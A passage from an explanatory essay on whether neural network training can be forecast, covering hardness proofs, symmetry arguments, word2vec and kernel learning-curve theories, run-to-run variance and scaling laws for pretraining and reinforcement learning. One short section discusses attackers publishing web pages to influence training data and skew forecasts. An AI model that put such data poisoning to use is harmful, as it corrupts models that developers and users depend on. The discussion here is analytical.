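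They found some large-scale rule for 240 of the 256 automata. Rule 30 is among the 16 exceptions, and they didn't know whether that reflects something deep or just their limited computing power. They also had no proof that rule 146 is irreducible, so this example only suggests that an irreducible system can have an informative large-scale rule.

They also give an artificial example that combines rule 110 and rule 128 into one system in which neither affects the other. The half that follows rule 128 is easy to forecast, but the forecast contains no information about the other half. A coarse forecast is therefore useful only if it includes the quantity someone wants to know. *The limited upside of interpretability*, which argues for irreducibility in AI agents, accepts that coarse models can make robust predictions of limited scope. A source it quotes says that a forest's overall mix of species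 may be roughly predictable even if nobody can say which tree will fill a particular gap.

### Wolfram's case for irreducibility in training

In his essay on machine learning, Wolfram argues that training depends on computational irreducibility. Many of his experiments replace the network with a grid of cells, each following one of two simple rules. To train the grid, the program repeatedly picks a random cell, switches its rule, and keeps the change if the result is no worse.

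In one experiment, training easily produced a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps. Different runs ended with different grids, most of which had no mechanism that Wolfram could recognise. Wolfram concludes that training finds complicated behaviour that happens to give the right result, rather than building a mechanism. On this view, irreducibility supplies a variety of behaviour to choose from and enough effective randomness to keep the search from getting stuck. It also means that making a system's behaviour predictable requires giving up some of its computing power.

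The main evidence that these grids are irreducible is that they look complicated. Rule 90 also looks complicated, but it has a formula. Wolfram's results also suggest that whether a solution has a recognisable mechanism depends on how one searches for it. The lifetime of 50 has a simple solution in which a single well-placed cell follows the second rule, but random changes normally miss it. In a similar task, Wolfram started from a uniform grid and made the best available change at each step, and this search found a regular, mechanical solution. SGD can also find a method that people can describe, as it did in the network that adds numbers modulo 113 by adding angles.

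A system can be hard to explain and still be predictable. When Wolfram trained grids to compute a simple function, the grids differed from run to run, but nearly all of them computed it accurately. Someone who had seen a few runs could have predicted that the next would succeed without knowing how any of the grids worked.

Wolfram's essay allows for what it calls pockets of reducibility, which are regularities that exist even inside an irreducible process. The smooth training curves of large networks are an example. Wolfram doubts that such regularities will reveal how a network processes information, and leaves open whether they will coincide with anything people care about. This is a narrower claim than saying that training is unpredictable, and only studies of real training runs can settle it.

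### When a shortcut turns up

For most processes, the evidence for irreducibility is that people have looked for a shortcut and found none. The claim that there is no shortcut to computing the scrambling learner's last bit rests on the same kind of evidence. In October 2026, two of the best-supported beliefs of this kind turned out to be false.

One was the assumption that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers among *n* that add up to zero, takes about *n*² steps. The other concerned all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps by the textbook method. After decades of work, nobody had lowered either exponent, and researchers had built a theory on the assumption that nobody could. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered them to 1.9992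 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results with the proof checker Lean. The two researchers had previously tried similar approaches without success. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

One algorithm led to fast methods for both problems because researchers had already linked them to a third. The third problem is to find which edges belong to a triangle in a graph with relatively few edges. Earlier work had shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into triangle problems, as evidence that finding triangles is hard. The same conversions turn a fast method for finding triangles into fast methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems. The new algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying long, thin matrices, and carries out only the operations that affect the entries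 it needs.

Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent for 3SUM reduces the work by only about 1% for a list of a million numbers, and would halve it only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Other hardness assumptions have not been refuted, including the one that satisfying a general logic formula with *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. With a shortcut as small as the one for 3SUM, forecasting the scrambling learner would still take about as much computation as before. But a shortcut could be much larger. Repeated squaring, for example, replaces a million doublings with 25 operations.

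## Checking whether ordinary networks and natural data fit the proofs

Researchers designed every run that the proofs show to be hard to forecast. Abbe and Sandon chose the starting weights of their networks, and Chatziafratis and colleagues chose the training data. The usual reply is that such worst-case results have little bearing on real training, which uses random starting weights and natural data.

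This reply makes one claim about weights and another about data, and both have to be checked for each training run because a run may satisfy only one of them. Fine-tuning, for example, continues training a finished model, so its starting weights are far from random. A model that does start from random weights may still train on text that somebody wrote to influence it.

### Random weights give every input the same role

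In a *fully connected* network, every unit in the first layer receives every input. Engineers usually draw the weights of a layer independently from the same bell curve, so no input has a special role before training. If somebody shuffled the pixels of every photograph in a dataset in the same way, people could no longer recognize the pictures, but a fully connected network trained on them would do as well on average as one trained on the originals. Abbe and Boix-Adsera call a training method *equivariant* if changing the data in a certain way changes the trained model in the matching way, apart from random variation.

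This gives us a free forecast. Someone who has trained on the original photographs a few times knows how accurate networks will be after training on the shuffled ones. But the same symmetry prevents ordinary networks from being universal:

1. Suppose an ordinary network can learn some function.
2. By symmetry, it can learn every version of that function with the inputs in a different order, just as easily.
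3. If there are very many versions and they have almost nothing in common, the average gradient is nearly the same for all of them, so it can't lead the network to the right one.
4. The network therefore can't learn those versions, and so it can't learn the original function either.

The parity network escapes this because its designer gave each input its own place in the circuit.

Abbe and Boix-Adsera measure what the versions have in common with a number *C*, the alignment. It is the highest average squared correlation that any single function can have with the versions. For the parity of *k* positions out of *n*, no two versions correlate at all, so *C* is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose the positions. Their theorem covers gradient descent that averages over all the data and adds noise to each step. The probability that *T* steps lower the loss by at least ε, compared with always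 answering zero, is at most

$$\frac{\eta R\sqrt{TC}}{2\tau} + \frac{C}{\varepsilon}$$

Here η is the step size, τ is the size of the noise, and *R* is a cap on how strongly the network's output can respond to a change in its weights.

For the parity of 50 positions out of 100, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose the positions, so *C* is about 10⁻²⁹. With a million steps of size 0.1, a cap of 1,000 and noise of 0.001, the probability of getting the loss from 1 down to 0.99 is less than 1 in 6 million. For the parity of 3 positions, there are so few ways to choose them that the bound on this probability is far above 1 and rules out nothing.

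Abbe and Boix-Adsera show that, for inputs of 1 and −1, fully connected networks with symmetric random weights can do noticeably better than always answering zero if and only if the function they are learning correlates noticeably with the parity of a few inputs, or of all but a few. Adding layers doesn't remove this limit.

### An easy sum that an ordinary network probably can't learn

That theorem depends on averaging and noise, and SGD on single examples can avoid both, so Abbe and Boix-Adsera use a cryptographic assumption for SGD. Their example has *n* random inputs, each 1 or −1, and the label is the remainder when the sum of the inputs is divided by 8, plus a little noise. A programmer could write a learner that predicts this label correctly without seeing any data. If the assumption holds, a fully connected network whose initial weights are drawn from a bell curve can't learn to do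 so with SGD in polynomial time.

The bell curve is symmetric around zero, so the sign of an input has no special role either. A network that can learn the plain sum can therefore also learn it after somebody flips the signs of a secret set of inputs. Let *A* be the number of inputs equal to −1, *B* the number of inputs in the secret set, and *p* the number that are both. After the flips, the sum is

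$$n - 2A - 2B + 4p$$

For example, flipping the first and third of the inputs −1, −1 and 1 gives 1, −1 and −1. These add up to −1, which matches the formula's 3 − 4 − 4 + 4 = −1. Adding 8 doesn't change the remainder, so all that matters about *p* is whether it is odd or even. If we read −1 as the bit 1, this is the parity of the bits in the secret positions.

So a network that could learn every flipped sum could also find hidden parities, even from noisy labels. Gaussian elimination finds them easily when the labels are correct, but a few wrong labels make it fail. Finding a hidden parity when a fixed share of the labels is wrong is called *learning parity with noise*, and cryptographers assume that no efficient method can do it.

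If they are right, step 1 of the argument from universality fails for ordinary fully connected networks. We can also forecast the error at the end of the run. The other terms in the formula can at best narrow the answer down to two values that differ by 4. If a network can't learn the parity, its best guess is halfway between them, which is always off by 2, so its squared error will stay at about 4 or more.

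A network that isn't universal can still be hard to forecast. The linear classifier of Chatziafratis and colleagues can't learn the parity of two bits, and its weights all start at zero, the most symmetric start possible. But forecasting the details of its training is PSPACE-hard, because the data are designed to break the symmetry between its inputs from the first step on.

### Forecasting when SGD will learn a product of three inputs

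For some functions that ordinary networks can learn, theory can forecast what SGD will pick up first and how long it will take. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied targets that depend on only a few out of many random inputs. Compare these two, where each of the *n* inputs is 1 or −1:

- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃
- x₁x₂x₃

Both targets depend on the same three inputs, which SGD has to identify during training. It can find them one at a time for the first target but has to find all three at once for the second.

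The reason is that the targets push on a unit's weights with different strengths. At the start, every weight is about 1/√*n*. For x₁x₂x₃, the unit's output correlates with the target only through the product of all three weights, so the push on the first weight is proportional to the product of the other two, or about 1/*n*. Each example also adds a random push of about 1, so it takes about *n*² examples for the steady push of 1/*n* to stand out from the noise.

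In the first target, the term x₁ pushes the first weight at full strength. Once that weight is large, x₁x₂ pushes strongly on the second weight, and once both are large, x₁x₂x₃ pushes strongly on the third.

Abbe and colleagues measure the difference with a number they call the *leap*. It is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered so that each adds as few as possible. They predict that learning a target with leap *k* takes about *n* steps if *k* is 1 or 2, and about *n*^(*k*−1) steps if *k* is larger.

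| Target | Leap | Steps grow like | *n* = 100 | *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | *n* | 100 | 1,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | *n*² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they don't give the number of steps. When Abbe and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer network on the first target with 50 inputs, it found the three relevant inputs in somewhat under 5,000 steps, each on a batch of 100 examples. A small pilot run can supply the missing constant. If *n* then grows tenfold, the first target should take about 10 times as many steps and the second about 100 times.

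The theory can also predict a sudden improvement that isn't visible in the error curve beforehand. In another experiment with 100 inputs, the target had four terms, with 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each containing all the variables of the one before. The network learned the first term in roughly *n* steps, the next two in about *n*³ each and the last in about *n*⁴. The error dropped as the network learned each term, but hardly changed for long stretches in between, so extending the curve from one of those stretches would have predicted no further progress.

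The general rule is a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks with bell-curve inputs, trained one layer at a time with bounded weights. Their proof covers the product x₁x₂x₃ and sums in which every term adds at least two new variables. It doesn't cover the first target in the table, but the same three researchers showed in 2022 that very wide two-layer networks learn such targets in about *n* steps. The rule has exceptions for some rare choices of coefficients. The forecaster must also know the target, and so already knows the right answers, and can use the theory only to predict when the network will find them.

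### Forecasting word embeddings from word counts

The inputs in these theorems are independent of each other, unlike the words in a text or the pixels in a photograph. But in at least two cases, researchers have predicted what a model learns from real data by measuring a few statistics of the data.

One case is *word2vec*, a method from 2013 that turns each word into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Words that often occur close together get similar embeddings. Although nobody builds this into the loss, training also makes the difference between the embeddings of "man" and "woman" close to the difference between those of "king" and "queen", so simple arithmetic can complete analogies.

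Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what a slightly simplified version of word2vec learns. Their theory needs only word counts. Let *P*ᵢ be the share of all words that are word *i*, and *P*ᵢⱼ the probability of finding words *i* and *j* close together. For each pair, compute

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

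If two words each make up one in every thousand words, they should appear together by chance in one of every million pairs. If they appear together three times as often as that, *M* is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. *M* is 0 if they appear together as often as expected by chance, and −2 if they never appear together.

A standard technique splits the table of all these values into separate patterns, each with a strength λ. In Wikipedia, the three strongest patterns correspond to biography, government and geography. An embedding of 200 numbers has room for 200 patterns. Training learns the strongest 200, one after another, and each appears at about the time

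$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\lambda}{s^2}$$

where *s* is the pattern's size in the starting weights. If *s*² is one millionth, a pattern of strength 10 appears at time 1.6 and a pattern of strength 5 at time 3.1. So the theory predicts the final embeddings (except for a rotation, which doesn't affect how they relate to each other) and the order and timing in which training builds them up.

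Word2vec completed 68.0% of a standard set of analogies after training on two billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000. Embeddings computed directly from the table, without training, completed 66.3%, compared with 50.6% for the best earlier method of this kind. Building and splitting the table takes about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, which Karkada and colleagues say is often faster than training. However, two sets of embeddings with similar scores can still disagree on individual analogies.

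The theory replaces word2vec's loss with an approximation and assumes that all word pairs count equally. It also assumes tiny starting weights and infinitely small steps, but its predictions matched experiments that met neither condition. For random starting weights, Karkada and colleagues give a derivation that they think could become a full proof.

The larger limit is that language models are far more complicated than word2vec, which is a two-layer network without any nonlinear units. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) comes somewhat closer to a language model by studying a simplified model of next-word prediction. Concepts also emerge in that model as the main patterns in the statistics of the training data.

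### Forecasting learning curves from image statistics

The other case is *kernel regression*, which predicts a new input's label from the labels of the training examples, giving more weight to examples that are similar to the input. A fixed formula, the kernel, measures the similarity. Infinitely wide neural networks become equivalent to kernel regression if their starting weights have a certain scale, so theorists often use kernel regression as a stand-in for neural networks.

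Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, forecast kernel regression's error on new inputs for any number of training examples. They need to measure how much the data vary in each direction and how the correct labels break down into polynomials of the inputs. They assign each polynomial a strength, and kernel regression learns stronger polynomials from fewer examples. A polynomial's strength is a factor from the kernel multiplied by the variance along each direction in the polynomial, once for each time that direction appears.

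Suppose the data have a variance of 0.1 along one direction, z₁, and 0.005 along another, z₂, and the kernel's factors are all 1. The strengths are then 0.1 for z₁, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for z₁², 0.005 for z₂, and 0.0005 for z₁z₂. So kernel regression learns a curved pattern along z₁ before a straight one along z₂, although a general preference for simple patterns would suggest the opposite order.

The predicted learning curves matched the measured ones well on the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. The theory predicted the actual number of examples needed to reach a given error, without a pilot run to fit a constant.

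The forecast works under three conditions. The kernel's factors must shrink quickly enough for complicated polynomials, the data must have many dimensions for some kernels, and the data's distribution must look roughly like a bell curve in each direction. The last condition favours complex data. The match got worse from CIFAR to SVHN, then to the handwritten digits of MNIST, and finally to ordinary tables of data. The forecaster also needs a labelled sample to break the labels down into polynomials.

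Kernel regression uses a fixed measure of similarity, whereas neural networks usually learn new features as they train. But the theory also predicted relative training times for networks that learn features. When Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks on one polynomial at a time, the training time grew in proportion to 1/√strength, a relationship they observed but did not prove. In the example, the square of z₁ would take about three times as long to learn as z₁ itself.

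### The case for an average-case theory

Simon and colleagues cite results like these as early parts of a general theory of deep learning. Three of them, Simon, Karkada and Turnbull, also helped write the kernel paper, so the two papers are not independent. The theory would describe typical training and prioritize accurate predictions of averages over worst-case guarantees. They call it nearly hopeless to track the individual weights of a large network, and they expect the theory to fail for many small or handcrafted systems. The classifier that computes with its training data is such a system, so it wouldn't be evidence against their theory.

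One regularity they describe concerns the *sharpness* of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. During full-batch gradient descent with step size η, sharpness typically rises until it is close to 2/η and then stays there. With a step size of 0.01, it should level off near 200. The number comes from how gradient descent behaves in a bowl-shaped valley with curvature *S*, where each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*S*. At *S* = 150 the factor is −0.5, so the distance shrinks, but at *S* = 250 it is −1.5, and the steps overshoot further each time. Three kinds of network showed this pattern on the same collection of small images.

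They also point out that very different networks often learn much the same thing. For example, two common designs of image generator produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. This suggests that the outcome depends mainly on the data and less on the details of the network.

Worst-case hardness isn't among the five objections that Simon and colleagues answer:

- *Decades of work have produced no theory.* They reply that the success of deep learning is recent, and that researchers now have far more to measure and more people to do it.
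- *Language models are too complicated.* They agree that a full account will take a long time, but partial theories already help, for instance by showing how to carry a step size over from a small model to a large one.
- *Only high-level behaviour matters.* They compare their theory to physics and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology, and think both are necessary.
- *What we need is a theory of data.* They want that as well.
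- *AI will understand itself first.* They think it unlikely that AI working alone will suddenly solve the problem. They wrote this in April 2026, before Claude found the faster algorithm for 3SUM, and it looks less unlikely now.

This is a good case that typical training has regularities worth looking for, but it doesn't show that anyone can yet forecast the training of a large language model in any detail. Simon and colleagues list two of the main missing parts as open problems: a solvable model of deep networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs, and a theory of the structure in natural data.

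### How far real training departs from random weights and natural data

None of the proofs shows that training on program code amounts to running it. If it did, the large amount of code in language models' training data would support the argument from universality. In the construction by Chatziafratis and colleagues, a training example acts as part of a logic gate because its numbers have exactly the right sizes and it arrives at exactly the right moment. In ordinary text, a program is a string of characters for the model to predict. Training may well produce a model that can work out what short programs do, but then the finished model does the computing, not the training process. The training data also includes the results of computations, such as log files and tables, so the forecaster doesn't have to repeat those computations.

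Some data also comes from people or programs with a purpose. Anyone can publish web pages hoping a developer will train on them, and developers use text that other models have written. But the PSPACE-hardness proof requires that someone control all of a simple model's data and its order. An attacker who contributes a few pages out of billions, which the developer then shuffles, has far less control, and it is only a conjecture that they could do anything similar to a large network.

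Data chosen by an attacker can also spoil a forecast more simply, by violating its assumptions. The kernel theory, for example, assumes that the data roughly follow a bell curve. The word2vec theory makes no assumptions about the text. If an attacker takes two words that appear together as often as chance predicts and makes them appear together three times as often, their entry in the table goes from 0 to 1 and the forecast changes to match. But the forecaster needs the text in advance, and when a model trains on its own attempts at a task, as in reinforcement learning, the data don't exist until training is under way.

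Another objection is that hard problems aren't always rare. A cipher would be useless if only a few keys were hard to guess, so cryptography needs problems that are hard for almost every random choice. Learning parity with noise is one such problem, and the sum modulo 8 extends that hardness to a standard network with random weights and random inputs. But we can still easily predict the outcome in that example, because the hard part is learning and we know that the network will fail at it.

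Forecasting is hard on average only if the result of training depends on a long computation that nobody can shorten. The scrambling learner seems to meet this condition for almost every first example, but its network needs designed weights. It is a conjecture that training ever meets the condition with ordinary weights and natural data.

Fine-tuning is the clearest exception to the claim about random weights. It starts from a trained network, in which different inputs have very different roles, so the symmetry argument does not apply. The weights of a trained network could happen to work like the memory and logic gates that Abbe and Sandon designed, but these proofs give no reason to think they do.

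There is some evidence that fine-tuning may even be easier to forecast than training from scratch. Simon and colleagues cite recent findings that language models stay close to a *linearised* regime during fine-tuning. The weights θ move so little from their starting values θ₀ that the output is nearly a linear function of the change:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

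If this approximation were exact and the loss were squared error, each update would be an affine map, and the shortcut by repeated squaring would apply. But the approximation isn't perfect and language models usually train on a different loss, so this is only a reason to look for a method of prediction. Some fine-tuning runs have also surprised the people who carried them out.

### If networks learn something like programs

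*Deep learning as program synthesis* suggests that networks may learn something like programs even with ordinary weights and natural data. It proposes that deep learning works because training searches for simple algorithms, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. The ideal version of this search is *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every program that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can do this exactly, and even the approximations take exponentially long. The essay suggests that gradient descent gets similar results in a very different and much faster way.

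The evidence includes the network that adds numbers modulo 113 by adding angles, and InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on more than a million photographs. Researchers found that one of InceptionV1's units responds to dog heads, and that its strongest connections come from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A unit for cars draws on units for wheels, windows and car bodies. Many of these larger detectors share the same simple edge detectors, much as different parts of a program call the same subroutine.

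These examples show that some trained networks contain structures that people can read as algorithms. The essay labels the rest a hypothesis. The evidence doesn't show that training always finds such structures or consistently prefers simple ones.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it could make forecasting easier or harder. If training reliably found the simplest algorithm that fits the data, a person who knew that algorithm could forecast the result without training the network. For instance, someone who had thought of adding angles could have guessed how the addition network would work. But no general procedure can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so forecasters would still need some insight into each task. The hypothesis also doesn't make the emulation theorem apply to ordinary training, because it only implies that training produces a program, whereas in Abbe and Sandon's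 networks the weight updates themselves carry out a program that the designer chose.

### Two opposite mistakes

A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in a particular training run, though people impressed by the proofs tend to assume otherwise. For word2vec, finding the best-fitting embeddings is NP-hard in general if different word pairs can be weighted by arbitrary amounts. But word2vec's recommended settings are close to the special case in which all pairs count equally, and solving that case takes ten minutes. Someone who knew only the general result might have concluded that forecasting the embeddings was hopeless. One can catch this mistake by checking what the hard cases in the proof look like and whether anything in the run at hand plays the same role.

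It would also be a mistake to assume that training is easy to predict wherever it hasn't been proved hard to predict. The company with the coding assistant starts from random weights and trains on text and code in a shuffled order, so none of the hardness proofs applies to its run. The theories that successfully forecast training don't apply either, because the assistant's inputs aren't independent, its target isn't a short formula that somebody already knows, it has many nonlinear layers, and its features change as it trains. Scaling laws can often predict the run's average error, but there is no tested method for forecasting anything else about it.

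People make this mistake when they cite the weakness of a hardness proof as evidence that a forecast will work. To support the forecast, they would need to say which method they would use, what information it requires before the run, and how accurate its earlier forecasts for similar models were.

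## Deciding how exact the forecast has to be

The company with the coding assistant can choose how exact its forecast has to be. It could forecast the assistant's error rate to within two percentage points, which is coarse, or the assistant's exact answer to a particular task.

"Coarse" has three meanings, however, and one of them doesn't make forecasting any easier.

### Few bits, a tolerance, or an average

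A forecast can be coarse in any of these ways:

- It has few possible answers, such as yes or no.
- It may be off by some amount, such as two percentage points.
- It concerns an average over many inputs or many training runs.

Having few possible answers doesn't by itself make a question easier to forecast, because a yes or no can depend on every step of a billion-step computation. The scrambling learner's last bit and the PSPACE-hard question of whether the linear classifier's first weight ever becomes positive each have only two possible answers.

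Allowing a tolerance or forecasting an average can make forecasting easier, but only if the details this lets the forecaster ignore have little effect on the quantity being forecast. The scrambling learner gives the same answer to every question, so its share of "yes" answers is either 0% or 100%. Forecasting that share to within 40 points is as hard as forecasting a single answer, even though the tolerance is wide and the share is an average over all inputs.

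Averaging over *runs* does make this learner easy to forecast. If its first training example is random, about half of all runs should end with "yes", and we can work that out without doing any scrambling. However, the owner of one particular learner can't use this average to predict its answers.

Whether an average over inputs is stable from run to run depends on whether the answers vary together. Suppose we score each answer 1 or 0 and average over *n* inputs. The variance of that average between runs is

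$$\frac{v}{n} + \left(1 - \frac1n\right)c$$

where *v* is the variance of a single answer, averaged over the inputs, and *c* is the average covariance between the answers to two different inputs. If the answers were 10,000 separate coin tosses, *v* would be ¼ and *c* would be 0, and the average would have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. For the scrambling learner, *c* is also ¼, so the standard deviation is 50 points however many inputs we include.

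### Single answers change, average accuracy barely does

Researchers can measure this for real networks by repeating the same training many times. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each run made 64 passes through the training data and differed from the others only in its random choices. On average, the networks classified 94.42% of 10,000 test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

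Most of that small spread came from the choice of test images. When Jordan split the test images in half, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of just 0.033 points across runs.

Single answers are far less stable. In another experiment, Jordan trained pairs of networks with the same random choices, except that one network in each pair started with a single weight 0.1% larger. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images. Pairs with entirely different random choices disagreed on 5.19%. So a forecaster who knows everything about a run except the fourth digit of one starting weight can predict its individual answers hardly better than one who has only seen a different run.

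Both results can be true because the networks' mistakes are almost independent from one test image to another. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points. So *c* is close to zero, and the changes in individual answers mostly cancel. Simon and colleagues compare their proposed theory to statistical mechanics, which predicts summary statistics instead of the motion of each particle, and the comparison fits this classifier well.

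For classifiers that answer yes or no, Jordan derived a formula for the spread in test error between runs. It relies on calibration, meaning that if 30% of runs label certain images "cat", about 30% of those images really are cats. Let *q* be the share of runs that answer yes for an image. A run is wrong if it answers no when the truth is yes, or the reverse, and the total probability of these two cases is 2*q*(1 − *q*). The variance of a single answer is *q*(1 − *q*), half of that. If *c* is negligible, the variance of the test error is therefore the error rate divided by 2*n*. With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test images, this gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 yes-or-no tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it accounted for 99.6% of the differences in variance between them. The formula needs only the error rate, so a single run is enough to estimate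 how much further runs would vary.

### When a small change matters

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when this sensitivity arises during training. They made two copies of a network, changed one slightly at a chosen moment, and then trained both on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness removed. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two finished networks' weights. If the loss rises along the line, there is a *barrier*, and the two runs have ended in different valleys of the loss.

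Changing one weight at the start by much less than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware was enough to produce a barrier. Rearranging the units did not lower the barrier, which suggests that the networks differed in more than the order of their units. Meanwhile, the altered networks averaged 89% test accuracy, with a spread too small to show in the rounded figures.

The most sensitive period is short. The same changes led to much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues made them at step 125 of 25,000, or 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights still had an effect. The distance between the two copies also didn't grow exponentially, which it would in a textbook chaotic system, so the title's comparison to the butterfly effect is loose.

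This suggests making forecasts from a point shortly after the start of training, when small errors in the forecaster's calculation are less likely to ruin the result. The calculation could still be long, but an approximate method is unlikely to work if small errors would ruin the result.

Fine-tuning shows that predictability depends on which quantity is being forecast. Kwok and colleagues took image classifiers trained on one set of photographs and fine-tuned them on another. The final weights of the two copies were about 40 units apart, whether the initial change was 0.001% or 1% of the size of the initial weights, but the barrier between them was zero to two decimal places. Tiny changes therefore altered the exact weights but not the valley in which training ended. This stability was less reliable in language models. On some tasks, a version of the language model BERT became *more* sensitive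 during fine-tuning after longer initial training, so it is unsafe to assume that fine-tuning is always easier to forecast than training from scratch.

Even whether training works can depend on fine detail. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein reported in 2024 that the boundary between settings for which training converges and settings for which it diverges is a fractal. Zooming in on a map of step sizes kept revealing finer structure, over more than ten orders of magnitude. Whether a run converges can depend on the tenth digit of the step size close to the boundary, but is easy to predict far from it.

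### Averages that differ between runs

Average accuracy isn't always stable either. Jordan trained 1,000 larger classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and tested them on several kinds of image:

| Test images | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy between runs |
|---|---|
| Photographs like the training data | 0.034 points |
| A newer collection meant to be similar | 0.071 points |
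| Photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 points |
| Sketches | 0.257 points |

The spread on sketches is still small, but more than seven times the spread on ordinary photographs. It comes from *c*, because some networks are better at sketches in general, so averaging over more sketches wouldn't remove it. A forecast for inputs unlike the training data therefore needs a wider tolerance, or an average over runs as well as inputs.

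Fine-tuning the larger version of BERT gave much more variable results. In 1,000 runs on a task with about 3,700 training examples, Jordan estimates that true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. Even a forecaster who knew the average exactly would be off by more than two points on roughly a third of the larger model's runs, but on almost none of the smaller model's.

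The step size also affects how much runs differ in accuracy. When Jordan doubled it from the most accurate setting, the variance in true accuracy rose about fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best step size is generally the largest one that doesn't make runs differ much in quality. If so, engineers who tune the step size for accuracy also tend to make average accuracy more predictable.

### Forecasting loss and reward from less training

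*Scaling laws* predict stable averages. They are simple formulas, fitted to small or short training runs, for how performance changes with the amount of computing, data or model size. The best-established ones predict the loss during *pretraining*, the first and usually longest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. That loss is an average over a very large number of predictions.

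OpenAI showed in 2023 that it could accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Those forecasts were mostly good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because its training data don't exist in advance. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained language models on mathematics problems and measured their pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted this curve:

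$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *C* is the amount of computing used so far, *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, and *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. *C*_mid is the amount of computing at which the pass rate has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply it rises.

An invented run shows how the extrapolation works. The pass rate starts at 20%, reaches 40% after 4,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and 50% after 12,000. If we assume that *B* is 1, these figures determine the rest: the ceiling is 60%, and *C*_mid is 4,000. At 36,000 GPU-hours, the curve gives

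$$20 + \frac{40}{1 + 4{,}000/36{,}000} = 56\%$$

Another forecaster might notice that tripling the computing from 4,000 to 12,000 hours added ten points, and assume that every further tripling will do the same. This fits the two measurements equally well:

| GPU-hours | Curve with a ceiling | Ten points per tripling | Share of the run already paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 56% | 60% | 33% |
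| 108,000 | 58.6% | 70% | 11% |

Forecasting further ahead requires completing a smaller share of the run first, but the forecast then depends more on choosing the right curve.

Khatri and colleagues ran into this problem on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted two kinds of curve to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours. A *power law*, the kind usually fitted to pretraining loss, gave a ceiling of 100%. The curve above gave 64.5%, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. When they left out the data before 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the other estimate stayed the same. The ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points across three repeated runs, so they suggest an error margin of two points.

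These forecasts are much more expensive than OpenAI's:

| Quantity | Computing used for the forecast, as a share of the run |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's final loss | At most 0.01% for each small model |
| GPT-4's success on some programming problems | At most 0.1% for each small model |
| Pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter model at 100,000 GPU-hours | 50% |
| Pass rate of a larger model at 45,000 GPU-hours | 36% |

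A budget of 1% wouldn't cover either of the last two. They are useful for deciding whether to continue a run, since the first part isn't wasted if the run continues. Khatri and colleagues mainly used such curves to compare training methods before spending more on the best one.

A forecast made halfway through should also beat the guess that nothing will change. In the invented run, the pass rate is 57.2% at 54,000 hours and 58.6% at 108,000. Someone who expected no further improvement would be wrong by only 1.4 points, within the two-point margin. A correct forecast is more impressive if made while the curve was still climbing steeply.

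The forecasting method also assumes that training stays stable. The training method that Khatri and colleagues started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers were cut off for being too long. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier data could not have predicted this.

### From loss to particular tasks

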